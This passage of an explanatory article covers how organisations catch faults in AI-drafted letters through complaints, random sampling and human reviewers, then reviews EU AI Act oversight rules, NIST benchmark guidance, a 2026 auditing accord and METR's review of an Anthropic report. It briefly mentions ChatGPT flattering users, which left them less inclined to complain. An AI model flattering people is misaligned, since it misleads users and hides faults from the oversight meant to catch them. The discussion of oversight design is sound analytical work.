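Complaints can come from anyone who receives a letter. If 50 letters contain a fault that one customer in ten would report, the chance that nobody complains is only 0.5%. A random sample of 200 letters is far more likely to miss the fault. But customers can't complain about a payment they don't know they were owed, and they may not object to a fault that pleases them, as ChatGPT's flattery did. The insurer also can't use complaints to estimate how common a fault is unless it knows what share of affected customers report it.

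An office can use all three methods, for instance by giving half its review time to high-risk letters, a quarter to random ones and the rest to complaints. It should record which method found each fault, so nobody later mistakes the fault rate among complaints for the rate in all letters.

Some offices have a person approve every letter before it goes out. That removes the sampling problem, but if the reviewer catches half of the faults, about 25 of the 50 faulty letters will still reach customers. An office can measure the reviewer's detection rate by planting known faults.

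### What official rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages over several years, covers human review. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not specify a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or how many outputs they must check, so an organisation could meet much of it through training, good design and expert judgement.

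For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were independent, a quarter would get through, compared with half for a single reviewer.

Article 15 of the Act comes closer to requiring measured reliability. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. But the declared figure is for the system alone, and the combined accuracy of the system and its human reviewer could be quite different, as the medical advice study by Bean and colleagues showed.

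In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and report the results with their uncertainty. The guidance is the most explicit of the three about measurement, but it is voluntary and does not set a minimum score.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies more on outside judgement. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Neither deadline comes with a required success rate, and an audit of controls may check whether a company followed its own procedures without measuring how often its models fail.

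How much such auditors add will depend on their access and independence. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic shared the survey questions, and METR discovered from them that the lowest answer staff could choose was "below 50%". Anthropic could also veto the review's publication, though it allowed METR to publish without redactions. METR wants future agreements to limit that power to redacting sensitive information.
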